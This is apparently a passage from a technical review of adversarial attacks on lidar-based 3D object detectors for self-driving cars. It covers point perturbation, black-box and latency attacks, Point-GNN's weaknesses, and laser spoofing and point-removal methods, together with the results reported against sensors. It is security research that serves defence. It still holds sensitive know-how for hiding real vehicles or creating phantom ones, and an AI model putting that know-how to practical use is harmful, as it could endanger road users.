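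Chandorkar and colleagues count an attack as successful if the confidence is below 0.15. By this rule, moving points succeeded for 70% of objects on average, and each of the other three white-box attacks succeeded for 48% to 50%.

### Why the two studies disagree about pillars

When attacks moved points, PointPillars kept 7.3% of its mAP in the study by Zhang and colleagues and 90% of its AP for cars in the study by Chandorkar and colleagues. The studies used different datasets, classes and attack methods, and may also have set different limits on how far points could move.

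Another possible explanation is that PointPillars is fragile only when the attacker optimizes the movements for its own encoder. When Zhang and colleagues calculated movements on the seven other detectors and applied them to PointPillars, it kept between 80% and 95% of its mAP. Under the movements from PointRCNN, PointPillars kept 81.3% and SECOND kept 49.8%, so PointPillars was more robust, as in the 2026 study. The attack in that study also had access to PointPillars, but it may have exploited the offsets less well than PGD did. Running both attacks on the same detector and dataset would settle the matter.

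The studies also disagree about whether denser point clouds help detectors withstand attacks. When points were moved, PDV kept 61.6% of its mAP on KITTI and 84.4% on Waymo, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to Waymo's higher resolution. Chandorkar and colleagues found that the voxel detectors suffered more damage on Waymo than on nuScenes, and argue that dense point clouds give an attacker more to manipulate. Neither study varied density alone. If Chandorkar and colleagues used each benchmark's usual scoring, Waymo's stricter limit on position errors may explain part of the difference they found.

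### A black-box attack that works in only one study

LiDAttack hides an object by adding a few points within 0.2 m of it. It needs only the detector's output, and it searches for the positions as follows:

1. It starts with 20 random sets of points and simulates how a lidar would record an object of each shape.
2. It runs the detector on each set. While the detector still recognizes the target, a set scores higher the lower the detector's confidence is. Once the target is hidden, sets also score higher if their points are close to the target and to each other.
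3. It recombines the best sets and changes some coordinates at random.
4. It tries further small changes to each set and occasionally accepts a worse one, to avoid getting stuck. Then it repeats the process for up to 1,000 rounds.

This takes about 20,000 runs of the detector for one object, not counting those in step 4. Chen and colleagues report that adding ten points succeeded against 87% of moderate-difficulty KITTI cars with PointPillars, 91% with PointRCNN and 73% with PV-RCNN++. With 40 points, the rates were 100%, 98% and 91%. On nuScenes, adding ten points succeeded against at least 86% of cars with PointPillars.

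In the 2026 study, the same attack on the same dataset did not change PointPillars' AP for cars. The largest drop for any detector on nuScenes was 2.6%, for FocalFormer3D on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

The success criterion can't explain much of this gap. Chen and colleagues count an attack as a success if the correct label's confidence is below the detector's default cutoff, which is similar to the rule in the 2026 study. They do not say that they excluded objects the detector already got wrong, but on KITTI these were no more than 13% of the objects in any category. AP could hide a successful attack that changed only a few objects per scene, but LiDAttack did not lower the detectors' average confidence in the 2026 study either.

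The search is a more plausible explanation for the attack's failure. Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that detectors "cannot be easily fooled by a universal noise pattern", but LiDAttack as originally described searches for a separate pattern for each object. If they used one pattern for many objects, or a much shorter search, one would expect the attack to fail. Chen and colleagues themselves found that success falls sharply when the added shape turns by more than 10 degrees, and that a new angle requires a new search.

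The original figures also need independent confirmation. With full access to PointPillars, Zhang and colleagues added 164 points to each KITTI scene, and the detector kept 89.8% of its mAP. The tests are not equivalent, because those points were not all near one car, but it would be surprising if a search without gradients could hide most cars with only ten points.

### Which parts of a car matter most

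*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* finds the parts of a car that influence the detector most and attacks them. It finds them with integrated gradients, a method for dividing credit for a network's output among its inputs. The gradient at a single position can be close to zero even for an important point, for instance when the confidence is already so high that it hardly changes. The researchers therefore moved each car's points from a corner of the surrounding region to their true positions in 25 steps and added up the gradients along the way.

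They then placed a grid of 64 × 32 cells over each car, aligned with its heading, and summed the contributions in each cell over thousands of scenes to produce one map per detector for all cars. The highest values lie along the edges, and the centre has low or negative values. PointPillars' map emphasizes one corner, while SECOND's has an L shape that follows two sides of the box. A lidar usually records the two sides of a car that face it, so one would expect the evidence to be there.

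The attack divides the view into frustums 1 degree wide, ranks them with the map, and either deletes the points in the highest-ranked ones or shifts them along their lines of sight. Deleting and shifting worked equally well. For KITTI cars 5 to 8 m away, attacking 30 frustums chosen with the map reduced the detector's recall to zero. When frustums were chosen at random, this took 50, which was the entire region around the car. On nuScenes, attacking 20 frustums chosen with the map hid 96.6% of cars, while simulated versions of two earlier attacks that target the middle of the object hid 78.3% and 73.5%.

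The maps also work on other detectors. On KITTI, with 30 frustums, a map made with PointPillars hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND, while a map made with SECOND itself hid 88.1%. A map made with KITTI worked as well on nuScenes as one made with nuScenes. An attacker therefore needs access to some detector to make a map, but it doesn't have to be the victim's.

The researchers conclude that detectors rely mostly on a small part of the object. Their ranking does find more useful regions than random choice does, but "small" is an overstatement for cars this close. At 6.5 m, the rear of a car 2 m wide covers about 17 degrees, so 20 frustums could remove all of it. Three frustums hid 97% of pedestrians, but at 10 m they cover half a metre, roughly the width of a person. Five frustums hid 94.5% of cars at around 25 m, where they span about 2.2 m, slightly more than the width of a car.

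Chandorkar and colleagues also tested the importance of different parts by shrinking each true box to 80% of its size, which left about half of the points inside and half outside. Attacking either half was about equally successful in most cases, except that dropping the inner points did more damage than dropping the outer ones. This seems to conflict with a map that highlights the edges, but the experiments are hard to compare because a frustum passes through the whole car and removes inner and outer points together.

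### Slowing the detector down

The attacks above cause wrong boxes, while SlowLiDAR slows the detector so that the car reacts late even if the boxes are right. Liu and colleagues examined each stage of the pipeline to find one that an attacker could slow down. Sorting points into cells takes time proportional to the number of points, so the attacker would have to add a great many. The main network does roughly the same amount of computation for every scene. The time for non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicate boxes, varies much more.

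Suppose 1,000 boxes pass the confidence cutoff. If they all overlap, the software keeps the best one, compares it with the other 999, deletes those and stops. If none overlap, it has to compare every pair, which takes 499,500 comparisons.

SlowLiDAR therefore moves existing points, or adds up to 3% more, to produce as many separate boxes as possible. One part of its loss raises the confidence of boxes that are below the cutoff. It stops rewarding higher confidence once a box is safely above the cutoff, so the attack doesn't waste effort on a few boxes. The other part keeps the boxes small and far apart by penalizing

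√(Sᵢ · Sⱼ)/Dᵢⱼ

for each pair, where Sᵢ and Sⱼ are the areas of the two boxes and Dᵢⱼ is the distance between their centres. The table shows the effect of moving points, as a multiple of the normal value on a GeForce RTX 3090 Ti graphics card. PIXOR is a detector that applies 2D convolutions to a bird's-eye view.

| Detector | Candidate boxes | Time for duplicate removal | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
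| VoxelNet | 49× | 15× | 3.9× |
| PointPillars | 167× | 10× | 4.1× |
| SECOND | 129× | 33× | 5.2× |
| PIXOR | 36× | 117× | 86× |

If a detector normally takes 50 milliseconds, a 4.1-fold increase in running time means a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 m before it gets the result, instead of 0.7 m. Adding points had a smaller effect, raising the total time to between 2.9 and 3.7 times normal for the first three detectors. Ordinary attacks such as PGD, which are designed to cause wrong predictions, hardly changed the running time.

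The extreme result for PIXOR is due more to software than to how the detector represents points. Liu and colleagues found that detectors that remove duplicates in Python were generally easier to slow down than those that do it in C++, a faster language. Limiting the number of candidate boxes also reduces the delay, but a strict limit lowers accuracy on normal scenes. PointRCNN was hard to slow down because it already generates thousands of candidates for every scene and then keeps relatively few. Detectors such as VoxelNeXt don't remove duplicates, so they lack the stage that this attack exploits, but the researchers did not test any detectors of this kind.

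The attack also depends heavily on knowing the detector. Points moved to slow down VoxelNet raised PointPillars' candidate boxes to only 4.4 times the normal number, compared with 167 times when the attack targeted PointPillars itself. Optimizing against several detectors at once raised the 4.4 to 8.3. All of these changes were digital. When the researchers accounted for the fixed directions of the laser beams, the number of boxes still rose to 91 times normal for PointPillars and 24 times for VoxelNet.

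An attacker can also deliver such an attack through the sensor data that cars share by radio. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), CP-FREEZER sends manipulated data to a car that combines its own view with those of other vehicles. The attack increased total processing time more than 90-fold, to over 3 seconds per frame, and succeeded in every attempt on a real test vehicle.

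## Graph networks for lidar and their behaviour under attack

Some lidar detectors work on points directly instead of sorting them into voxels or pillars. They keep each point's exact position and avoid the rounding step that makes gradient attacks less reliable, but they need another way to group points. Point-set networks regroup the points at every stage, while graph networks link each point to its neighbours once and reuse the links.

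### Point sets: PointNet++ and PointRCNN

PointNet applies the same small network to every point and takes the largest value of each feature over the whole set, as VoxelNet does within each voxel. The result describes the set overall but not its local shapes. To capture these, PointNet++ works in stages. It picks points spread across the scene, groups each with its neighbours, runs a small PointNet on every group, and uses the groups as the points for the next stage. Each stage has fewer points, and each point summarizes a larger area.

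PointRCNN uses PointNet++ to compute features, proposes boxes from the points that seem to lie on objects, and corrects the boxes in a second stage. 3DSSD has no second stage, and it chooses which points to keep partly by their features, so that more of them lie on objects.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, both detectors kept less than a fifth of their mAP when points moved by up to 10 cm. The researchers also calculated movements using a PointNet++ network that labels points and doesn't detect objects. These movements left SECOND with 48.1% of its mAP, Part-A² with 47.4% and Voxel R-CNN with 60.0%, whereas all three kept more than 70% when the attack used their own gradients. An attacker may therefore do more damage to a voxel detector by calculating the movements on a point-set network built for another task than by calculating them on the detector itself.

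By contrast, when an attack deleted 2% of the points, PointRCNN kept 68.5% of its mAP if its own gradients determined which points to delete, but only 43.9% if the voxel detector PDV's gradients did. PointRCNN's gradients therefore poorly identify the points that most affect its accuracy.

### How Point-GNN builds its graph

Shi and Rajkumar (2020), in *Point-GNN*, introduced a detector that avoids the repeated sampling and grouping of PointNet++, which is slow for large point clouds. For cars, it works as follows:

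1. It thins the point cloud with a grid of 0.4 m voxels. The remaining points are the vertices of the graph.
2. For each vertex, a small network encodes the reflectance and relative position of every original point within 1 m. Max pooling combines the results, and further layers turn them into 300 numbers, the vertex's initial state.
3. It links every pair of vertices less than 4 m apart.
4. It updates the state of every vertex three times, using the states of its neighbours.
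5. Each vertex predicts a class and a box for the object it belongs to.
6. It merges the boxes that belong to the same object.

The voxels only reduce the number of points, and later steps use the vertices' coordinates rather than voxel indices. A separate network for pedestrians and cyclists uses 0.2 m voxels and a 0.4 m encoding radius, and links vertices up to 1.6 m apart.

If xᵢ is the position of vertex i and sᵢ its state, one round of updates is

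Δxᵢ = h(sᵢ)

eᵢⱼ = f(xⱼ − xᵢ + Δxᵢ, sⱼ)

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + g(maxⱼ eᵢⱼ)

where f, g and h are small networks, different in each round. For every neighbour j, f turns its relative position and its state into a list of features eᵢⱼ. The vertex then takes the largest value of each feature over all its neighbours, and g turns these maxima into a correction to the vertex's state.

Shi and Rajkumar call the use of the offset Δxᵢ auto-registration. Two vertices 30 cm apart on the same car door have almost the same neighbours, but the neighbours' positions relative to each vertex differ by 30 cm. With the offset, the network can measure positions from a common reference. When plotted, the offsets pointed towards the centres of the vehicles. Auto-registration had little effect on accuracy. Validation AP for moderate cars rose from 76.8% to 77.0% with ordinary duplicate removal, and went from 78.4% to 78.3%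 with the merging method described below.

The links between vertices matter far more. With no update rounds, AP was 64.4%, because each vertex had information only about points within 1 m. AP rose to 77.9% with one round and 78.5% with two, but was 78.3% with three.

### How Point-GNN merges boxes

A car usually contains many vertices, and each predicts its own box. Ordinary non-maximum suppression can keep a misplaced box if it has the highest classification score. A partly hidden car can be easy to recognize even when the points don't show where it ends. Point-GNN instead takes the box with the highest score, collects all boxes that overlap it with an IoU above 0.01, and replaces the group with one box m that has the median position and size. The confidence of this box is

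z = (1 + o) · Σ IoU(m, bₖ) · dₖ

where dₖ is the classification score of box bₖ in the group. The occlusion factor o measures how much of the box its points span. For each of the box's three axes, the software finds the distance between the two outermost points inside the box. It multiplies the three distances and divides by the volume of the box. If the points in a 4 × 2 × 1.5 m box span 1 × 1.8 × 1.2 m, then o = 2.16/12 = 0.18.

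This method raised AP from 77.0% to 78.3%. On KITTI's test set, Point-GNN reached 79.5% for moderate cars, compared with 75.8% for PointRCNN and 75.0% for PointPillars. It scored 43.8% for pedestrians, about the same as PointPillars. Shi and Rajkumar suspect the vertices are too far apart for such small objects.

The detector was also slow, taking 643 milliseconds per frame on a GTX 1070 graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 9 m in that time. The update rounds took 363 milliseconds, building the graph took 121, and merging the boxes took 84. Shi and Rajkumar hadn't optimized the code, so these figures don't show how fast a graph detector can be.

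### Graphs that link objects

The vertices of a graph can also be whole objects. PointRGCN (2019) starts from the boxes that PointRCNN proposes and builds one graph among the points inside each box and another among the boxes, so that each box can be corrected using nearby ones. Object DGCNN (2021) starts from a bird's-eye view that a voxel or pillar network produces. Its vertices are object queries, similar to those in DETR3D, and each query takes information from the queries with the most similar features. It needs no separate step to remove duplicate detections.

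These designs probably also have different weaknesses. In Object DGCNN, a manipulated point first enters a grid, so the detector should share the grid's weaknesses. In both detectors, a false candidate object can affect the boxes of real objects linked to it. Neither effect appears to have been tested experimentally.

### What Point-GNN's design offers an attacker

The effects in this part follow from Point-GNN's equations and settings, not from attacks on the detector.

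Each round of updates in Point-GNN passes information along one link, which can be up to 4 m long. After three rounds, the state of a vertex can depend on vertices 12 m away and on original points another 1 m beyond them. A false point on the road could therefore influence the box of a car up to 13 m away, if there are vertices in between. For pedestrians the limit is 5.2 m. Voxel detectors also combine evidence over many metres through successive convolutions, so this weakness isn't specific to graphs. Using a single round would reduce the 13 m limit to 5 m and lower AP by only about half a point.

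Taking the maximum over all neighbours gives added points a strong influence, as max pooling does in a pillar, but here one point can affect a much larger area. On flat ground, about 300 cells 0.4 m wide lie within 4 m of a vertex. If each contains a vertex, one injected vertex becomes a neighbour of about 300 others and can replace their maxima. Other graph networks are closer to averaging. *A Survey on Graph Neural Networks and Graph Transformers in Computer Vision* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes graph convolutional networks, which add up the neighbours' states with normalized weights, and graph attention networks, which learn the weights. Shi and Rajkumar chose the maximum for its robustness, which holds for most missing points but not for added ones.

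An attacker can also affect the confidence score. In the example above, the points span 1 m of the box's 4 m length. Adding one point near the far end increases the span to 3.9 m, which raises o from 0.18 to 0.70 and the confidence by 44%. Points inside a box can't span more than the box itself, so o never exceeds 1 and adding points this way can at most double a score.

The number of agreeing vertices can matter more. Twenty boxes with a classification score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 with the median box add up to 14.4, while five such boxes add up to 3.6. Points spread over many cells therefore support a phantom car better than the same number in a few cells. To hide a car, an attacker must empty cells or change what the remaining vertices predict.

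The median gives an accurate box position as long as most of the boxes in the group are right. If five vertices place a car at 30.0, 30.1, 30.2, 33.0 and 33.0 m, the median is 30.2 m and the mean is 31.3 m. The median stays the same even if one of the boxes at 33 m has the highest classification score, whereas ordinary non-maximum suppression would keep that box.

But the low overlap limit can also let a false box hide a real car. Suppose two 4 m cars stand in line with a 1 m gap between them. A false box of the same size, centred on the gap, overlaps each car's box with an IoU of 0.23. If the false box has the highest score, the software groups both cars' boxes with it and returns a single box, probably on the car with more vertices, so the other car is missed. The attacker would have to make some vertex predict the false box with more confidence than any vertex on the real cars. With the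 overlap limit of 0.5 in PointPillars, the false box would not remove the correct boxes of either car.

The effect of small point movements is harder to predict. Point-GNN uses relative positions directly, as PointRCNN does, so an attacker should get useful gradients except where a point crosses a voxel boundary or a link reaches the 4 m limit. PointRCNN's results suggest that this makes a detector fragile. However, PointPillars seems to be fragile because its offsets are at most 8 cm along each axis. Point-GNN may be less fragile, since a 10 cm shift is small compared with distances of up to 1 m in its encoder and 4 m along its links.

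An attacker might also slow the detector down. If 200 false points fall in different cells of a region 4 m across, they form 19,900 links among themselves, in addition to their links with real vertices. Point-GNN limits each vertex to 256 incoming links during training but uses all of them at inference. The delay would depend on how many links the scene already has. SlowLiDAR didn't test a graph detector.

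### The Object Removal Attack

Hau, Co and colleagues (2021), in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, tested Point-GNN and PointRCNN against an attacker who moves lidar points off real objects. They assumed that the lidar records only the strongest echo in each direction, so a stronger false echo with a longer delay replaces the real one and moves the point behind the object on the same line of sight.

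The simulated attacker doesn't need access to the detector but has to know where the target is. The attack randomly selects some of the object's points within a 10-degree sector that starts at the left edge of the target's box, and moves each one back by a random distance. The limit was 200 points, which matched the capability of spoofing equipment at the time.

The researchers ran the attack on 3,769 KITTI validation scenes, one object class at a time. The table shows AP at moderate difficulty, with a required IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

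| Points moved | Car, Point-GNN | Car, PointRCNN | Pedestrian, Point-GNN | Pedestrian, PointRCNN | Cyclist, Point-GNN | Cyclist, PointRCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.82% | 78.61% | 70.34% | 54.88% | 64.44% | 56.33% |
| 10 | 78.33% | 65.09% | 70.25% | 42.96% | 64.17% | 39.04% |
| 20 | 71.38% | 59.57% | 64.01% | 40.38% | 52.78% | 31.67% |
| 40 | 62.50% | 54.36% | 55.57% | 35.84% | 36.70% | 24.36% |
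| 100 | 43.89% | 40.97% | 39.24% | 28.46% | 16.06% | 15.75% |
| 200 | 28.01% | 31.05% | 26.64% | 19.02% | 3.66% | 9.43% |

When the attacker could move 10 points, Point-GNN kept a larger share of its AP than PointRCNN in every class, but with 200 points it kept a smaller share for cars (32% against 40%) and cyclists (6% against 17%). The graph network seems to tolerate small losses better, but it has no clear advantage when the attacker can move most of an object's points.

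Shi and Rajkumar trained Point-GNN on 64-line lidar scans and tested it on validation data with some of the scan lines removed. AP for moderate cars fell from 78.3% to 69.0% with 32 lines, 50.2% with 16 and 21.0% with 8. The 8-line score is 27% of the original, so moving 200 points per car did almost as much damage as removing seven eighths of the lines.

Hau and colleagues found that recall fell more for objects further away, especially pedestrians and cyclists beyond 11 m, which they attribute to those objects having fewer points. The width of the sector should also matter, since ten degrees span 1.9 m at 11 m, enough for the rear of a car, but a 4 m side view fits only beyond about 23 m. The attack was weaker against close objects, which leave a car the least time to react, but a fast-moving car also needs to detect distant ones.

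These results come from a simulation, and the researchers left tests with real equipment for later work. They also chose the points at random, so the table probably understates what a better choice could do. They suggest genetic or Bayesian search to improve the selection. The paper also doesn't give the range of distances that the points move. If a car is 4 m long and faces directly away from the sensor, a point on its rear has to move about 4 m away from the sensor to leave the box.

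The clean scores that Hau and colleagues report for Point-GNN may also not be comparable with those for PointRCNN. They give Point-GNN an AP of 88.82% on moderate cars, while Shi and Rajkumar report 78.34% on a validation set of the same size. Hau and colleagues' scores for easy, moderate and hard cars (89.89%, 88.82% and 87.75%) are close to Shi and Rajkumar's bird's-eye-view scores (89.82%, 88.31% and 87.16%), which ignore errors in height. Hau and colleagues may have used this more lenient score for Point-GNN, or a version of the detector that had already trained on the validation scenes. The steep fall within each column is still good evidence that the attack works on both detectors.

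### Does thinning the points protect pedestrians?

Moving 10 lidar points lowered Point-GNN's AP for pedestrians by only 0.09 percentage points, while PointRCNN's fell by almost 12, possibly because Point-GNN thins the point cloud before it builds the graph. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall covers about 20 cells, each 0.2 m wide. If the lidar records 200 points on the person, each cell has about ten, and moving ten points at random will almost never empty a cell. The graph then keeps nearly all its vertices, and their initial states change little because the encoder takes the maximum over the remaining points.

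The explanation works less well for distant pedestrians. A person with 30 points has only one or two per cell, so moving ten of them would empty several cells. Yet AP also hardly changed for hard pedestrians, which include small and partly hidden ones (63.57% to 63.49%).

The results for cars fit this explanation even less well. Moving 10 points lowered AP for moderate cars by 10.5 percentage points, although thinning should protect cars better than pedestrians, because cars have more points at the same distance and Point-GNN uses cells twice as wide for them. The stricter IoU threshold for cars may be part of the reason, since an attack can spoil the fit of a box without hiding the object. PointRCNN also reduces the number of points in stages and uses max pooling, so these features alone can't explain why it did worse.

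Hau and colleagues did not investigate the cause. Repeating the attack on Point-GNN with several voxel sizes would test the explanation directly. It would also help to confirm the clean scores first, because a detector trained on the same pedestrians might recognize them even with a few points missing.

### Graph-spectral attacks on isolated shapes

Researchers have attacked graph networks more often on a simpler task, classifying the object in a small point cloud. A common target is DGCNN, a classifier that links each point to its nearest neighbours and chooses new neighbours in later layers by comparing features. *Point Cloud Attacks in Graph Spectral Domain* (Liu, Hu and Li, 2022) describes attacks on DGCNN and four other classifiers using GSDA++. This method uses a graph to decide how to move the points, but the target doesn't have to be a graph network.

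GSDA++ links each point to its ten nearest neighbours. From these links it builds the matrix L = D − A, where A has a 1 for each pair of linked points and D contains the number of links of each point. The eigenvectors of L are patterns over the points. Those with small eigenvalues (low frequencies) vary slowly from one point to its neighbours and describe the rough shape, while those with large eigenvalues (high frequencies) describe fine detail. If P contains the coordinates and U the eigenvectors, the attack computes

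P′ = U Δ Uᵀ P

Uᵀ P expresses the shape as a sum of the patterns, the diagonal matrix Δ strengthens or weakens each pattern, and U turns the result back into coordinates.

For example, suppose two linked points have heights of 1.0 and 1.2 m. The low-frequency part is their average, 1.1 m, and the high-frequency part is their deviations from it, −0.1 and +0.1 m. Doubling only the high-frequency part gives heights of 0.9 and 1.3 m, which makes the surface rougher without changing the average.

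Liu and colleagues use the classifier's gradients to adjust Δ over 500 steps. Their loss rewards a particular wrong class and penalizes large movements. It also penalizes changes to the 400 lowest frequencies, which contain about 90% of the energy of a shape with 1,024 points, so the rough shape stays nearly the same.

The attack succeeded every time on all five classifiers, as did the seven older attacks in the comparison, but it usually needed smaller changes. On DGCNN, the ℓ2 distance between the original and attacked shapes was 0.17, compared with 0.29 for the best attack by other researchers and 0.85 for FGSM. PointNet required slightly smaller changes than DGCNN, so the graph classifier was a little harder to fool.

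Shapes made to fool DGCNN also fooled PointNet++ in 85% of cases and a transformer classifier in 71%, but PointNet in only 34%. Like DGCNN, PointNet++ and the transformer combine features from local neighbourhoods, which may explain why the attack transfers to them better. But similar design doesn't guarantee transfer, since shapes made to fool PointNet++ fooled DGCNN in only 32% of cases.

A version of the attack that placed the points in voxels and changed the grid's frequencies succeeded on 92% of PointNet's inputs. After the defender removed the most isolated 5% of points, the voxel version's success rate fell to 4%, while the graph version still succeeded in 87% of cases. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to rounding positions to voxels.

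One defence trains classifiers on a mixture of normal shapes and shapes without the higher frequencies, and removes those frequencies from attacked inputs. This reduced the success rate of GSDA++ against DGCNN to 11% without lowering accuracy on clean shapes. An older attack that doesn't target particular frequencies still succeeded in 71% of cases, so the defence works mainly against attacks like GSDA++.

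These results may not apply to a detector on the road. The shapes come from ModelNet40, a collection of computer models of objects such as aeroplanes, with points spread evenly over the whole surface. A lidar usually records only the sides of a car that face it, in rows of points with gaps between them. A point's nearest neighbours are therefore often in the same row, which changes the graph and the meaning of its frequencies. GSDA++ can also move points in any direction, while a signal attack on a lidar mainly moves them along the beam.

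A classifier gives one answer for an already isolated object, while Point-GNN merges the predictions of many vertices and also has to place a box. An attacker would have to affect enough vertices to change the merged result. Finding all eigenvectors for a whole scene would also be slow, since the time normally grows with the cube of the number of points. For the 20,000 points that KITTI detectors use, it would take over 7,000 times as long as for 1,024. Attacking one car's points separately would avoid most of this computation.

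Thinning the point cloud might remove some of the fine detail that GSDA++ changes, but Point-GNN's encoder uses all the original points near each vertex. It is therefore unclear whether such an attack would still work.

### How little direct evidence there is

The short workshop paper by Hau and colleagues appears to be the only published attack on a graph detector for road scenes. Zhang and colleagues cite Point-GNN, but none of the eight detectors they tested is a graph network. Chandorkar and colleagues tested four detectors in 2026, all of which use voxels or pillars, and remark that very few studies examine attacks on lidar-only detectors. *LiDAR-SHIELD*, from October 2026, tests detection only with SECOND and PointPillars.

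*LiDAR-SHIELD* could make this gap easier to fill. Its attack software runs separately from the detector and requests a description of the model, its predictions and its gradients. To test Point-GNN, a researcher would mainly have to write the code that answers these requests, and could then run attacks that move, add and delete points. For now, PointRCNN's results are the closest available evidence on how a graph detector would respond to an attacker with full access.

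## Adding and erasing lidar points with external signals

The attacks on voxel and graph networks mostly change a point cloud in memory. On the road, an attacker has to make the lidar record false points or lose real ones, usually by aiming laser pulses at it, a technique called spoofing. The changes an attacker can make depend on how the sensor fires and which echoes it keeps.

### How a foreign pulse becomes a point

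After each shot, a lidar waits briefly for an echo. Its receiver can't distinguish the echo from other light that arrives during that time, as *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains. The lidar places each point in the direction it was scanning, so a pulse from another source that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the shot becomes a point 15 m away, even if the pulse came from a different direction.

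In the simplest attack, a relay, equipment at distance d detects the lidar's pulse and sends one back after a delay τ. The light still has to cover the distance d twice, so the point appears at

r = d + cτ/2

If an attacker 20 m away waits 100 nanoseconds after receiving the lidar's pulse before sending one back, the point appears at 35 m. A relay can't place a point nearer than the attacker because it can't send a pulse back before receiving one. To place a nearer point, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire and send a pulse before the lidar's own pulse arrives. This works if the lidar repeats a fixed firing pattern, and researchers call it synchronized spoofing.

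The Object Removal Attack assumes that the lidar keeps only the strongest echo in each direction, so that adding a bright false point also erases a real one. In the ATLAS simulations, Zhang and colleagues instead discard a false point if it lies behind all the real returns in its direction, and otherwise let it hide the returns behind it. The strongest-echo assumption fits the experiments with real lidars better, because attack pulses must be stronger than the real echoes to work.

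### How many points attackers have added

Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues relayed lidar pulses in 2015 and produced two ghost walls, according to the survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021). Shin, Kim and colleagues added synchronization in 2017, which let them place points close to the victim. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) reproduced this attack on the Velodyne VLP-16, a 16-beam lidar, and shaped the false points into patterns. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) imitated distant and partly hidden cars, which need few points.

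Two later laser attacks added thousands of points. Jin, Ji and colleagues developed PLA-LiDAR (2023), and Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues improved the optics and electronics of earlier equipment in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023). The counts in the table come from that study and from Zhang and colleagues. The distances come from a comparison by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025).

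| Attack | False points | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues (2015) | 200 or more | 1 m |
| Shin and colleagues (2017) | About 10 | 5 m |
| Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) | 20 or 60 | – |
| Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) | 140 or 200 | 5 m |
| PLA-LiDAR (2023) | 4,200 | 15 m |
| Sato and colleagues (2023) | Over 6,000 | 10 m |

The early point counts are uncertain. For the 2019 attack, the 2023 study gives about 20 points in a figure but 60 in its text. For the 2020 attack, it gives 200, while Zhang and colleagues give 140. One number may be the equipment's limit and the other the size of a typical pattern, but neither source explains the difference. The 2015 relay added 200 points but couldn't place them freely, so its count doesn't mean it was more capable than the 2017 attack.

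The attacker's ability to inject enough points to imitate a whole car is more important. Imitating a car just ahead of the lidar takes about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, according to the 2023 study. Earlier attackers could inject at most 200 points across 8 degrees, so they had to find patterns that exploited a weakness in the detector. An attacker with more than 6,000 points across over 80 degrees, nearly a quarter of a VLP-16 sweep, can copy a normal car. The researchers measured errors of about 10 cm for single points and shifts of about 35 cm between frames for the whole pattern, but errors of this size rarely stop a detector from reporting a car.

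In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used electromagnetic interference instead of light. They explain that the interference can affect the lidar's receiving circuit, the sensors that monitor its condition, and the parts that steer its beam. Zhang and colleagues report that the attack added 16,000 points. Defenses that check the timing of light pulses won't necessarily stop it, because the interference acts directly on the electronics.

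### How attackers erase points

Shin and colleagues also tried to blind a lidar with strong continuous light. This hid a metal plate of about 41 × 42 cm for less than four seconds, and hiding anything larger would have taken far more laser power.

In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) exploited the lidar's minimum range. Many lidars discard points closer than a set limit (1 m for the VLP-16) because measurements that close are unreliable. If a strong false echo arrives almost immediately after the laser fires, the lidar selects it over the real echo and then discards it, leaving no point in that direction. This physical removal attack erased about 4,000 points, enough to hide a pedestrian. It needs synchronization with the lidar and may fail on sensors with no minimum range, such as the Hesai XT32.

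In high-frequency removal, which Sato and colleagues introduced in 2023, the attacker sends pulses more often than the lidar fires, so that one lands in every measurement without synchronization. The first pulse can arrive at any time up to one pulse interval T after the lidar fires, so the researchers model the new distance as a random value between 0 and cT/2. If that range were 100 m, and the lidar normally recorded 200 points on a 4 m car, only about eight would land within the car's length by chance, and the rest would look like noise.

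On the VLP-16, high-frequency removal erased 78% of the points in the affected sector, compared with 97% for the synchronized attack. The difference had little effect on detection. In an outdoor test, the version of PointPillars in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, failed to detect five real vehicles for 100 consecutive frames.

### What newer sensors changed

Lidars from about 2019 onwards often have one of two features that keep nearby lidars from interfering with each other. Timing randomization varies when each shot fires, and pulse fingerprinting marks each shot with a pattern the echo must match. The XT32 seems to send two pulses per measurement and vary the gap between them. Either feature makes synchronization practically impossible, so Sato and colleagues fired unsynchronized pulses at the newer sensors in the table below.

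| Lidar | Protection | Points added | Points erased by high-frequency removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | About 19,200 |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | About 206,000 |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

The attacker could draw a chosen shape accurately only on the VLP-16 lidar. The VLP-32c fires two pulses at once, so false points come in pairs at the same distance. An Ouster lidar with random timing lost only 28 points, but that was because the researchers had no laser of the right wavelength.

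If the lidar fires earlier or later than the attacker expects, the false point ends up at the wrong distance. The standard deviation of this error was 1.5 m for the Helios and 7.5 to 110 m for the other sensors with random timing, enough to break up the shape of a car. The researchers simulated the effect with a phantom car up to 14 m ahead and five detectors trained on KITTI. Between 80% and 100% of attempts succeeded without randomization, which reduced the average to between 16% and 34%, depending on the detector.

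How much this helps depends on the training data. PointPillars trained on Waymo still detected the phantom in 16% of attempts on average, but the same network trained on nuScenes detected it in every attempt. The nuScenes version can detect a car from as few as ten points, so it may mistake almost any group of false points for one. The success criterion was also lenient, since any overlap between a detected box and the phantom's intended position counted.

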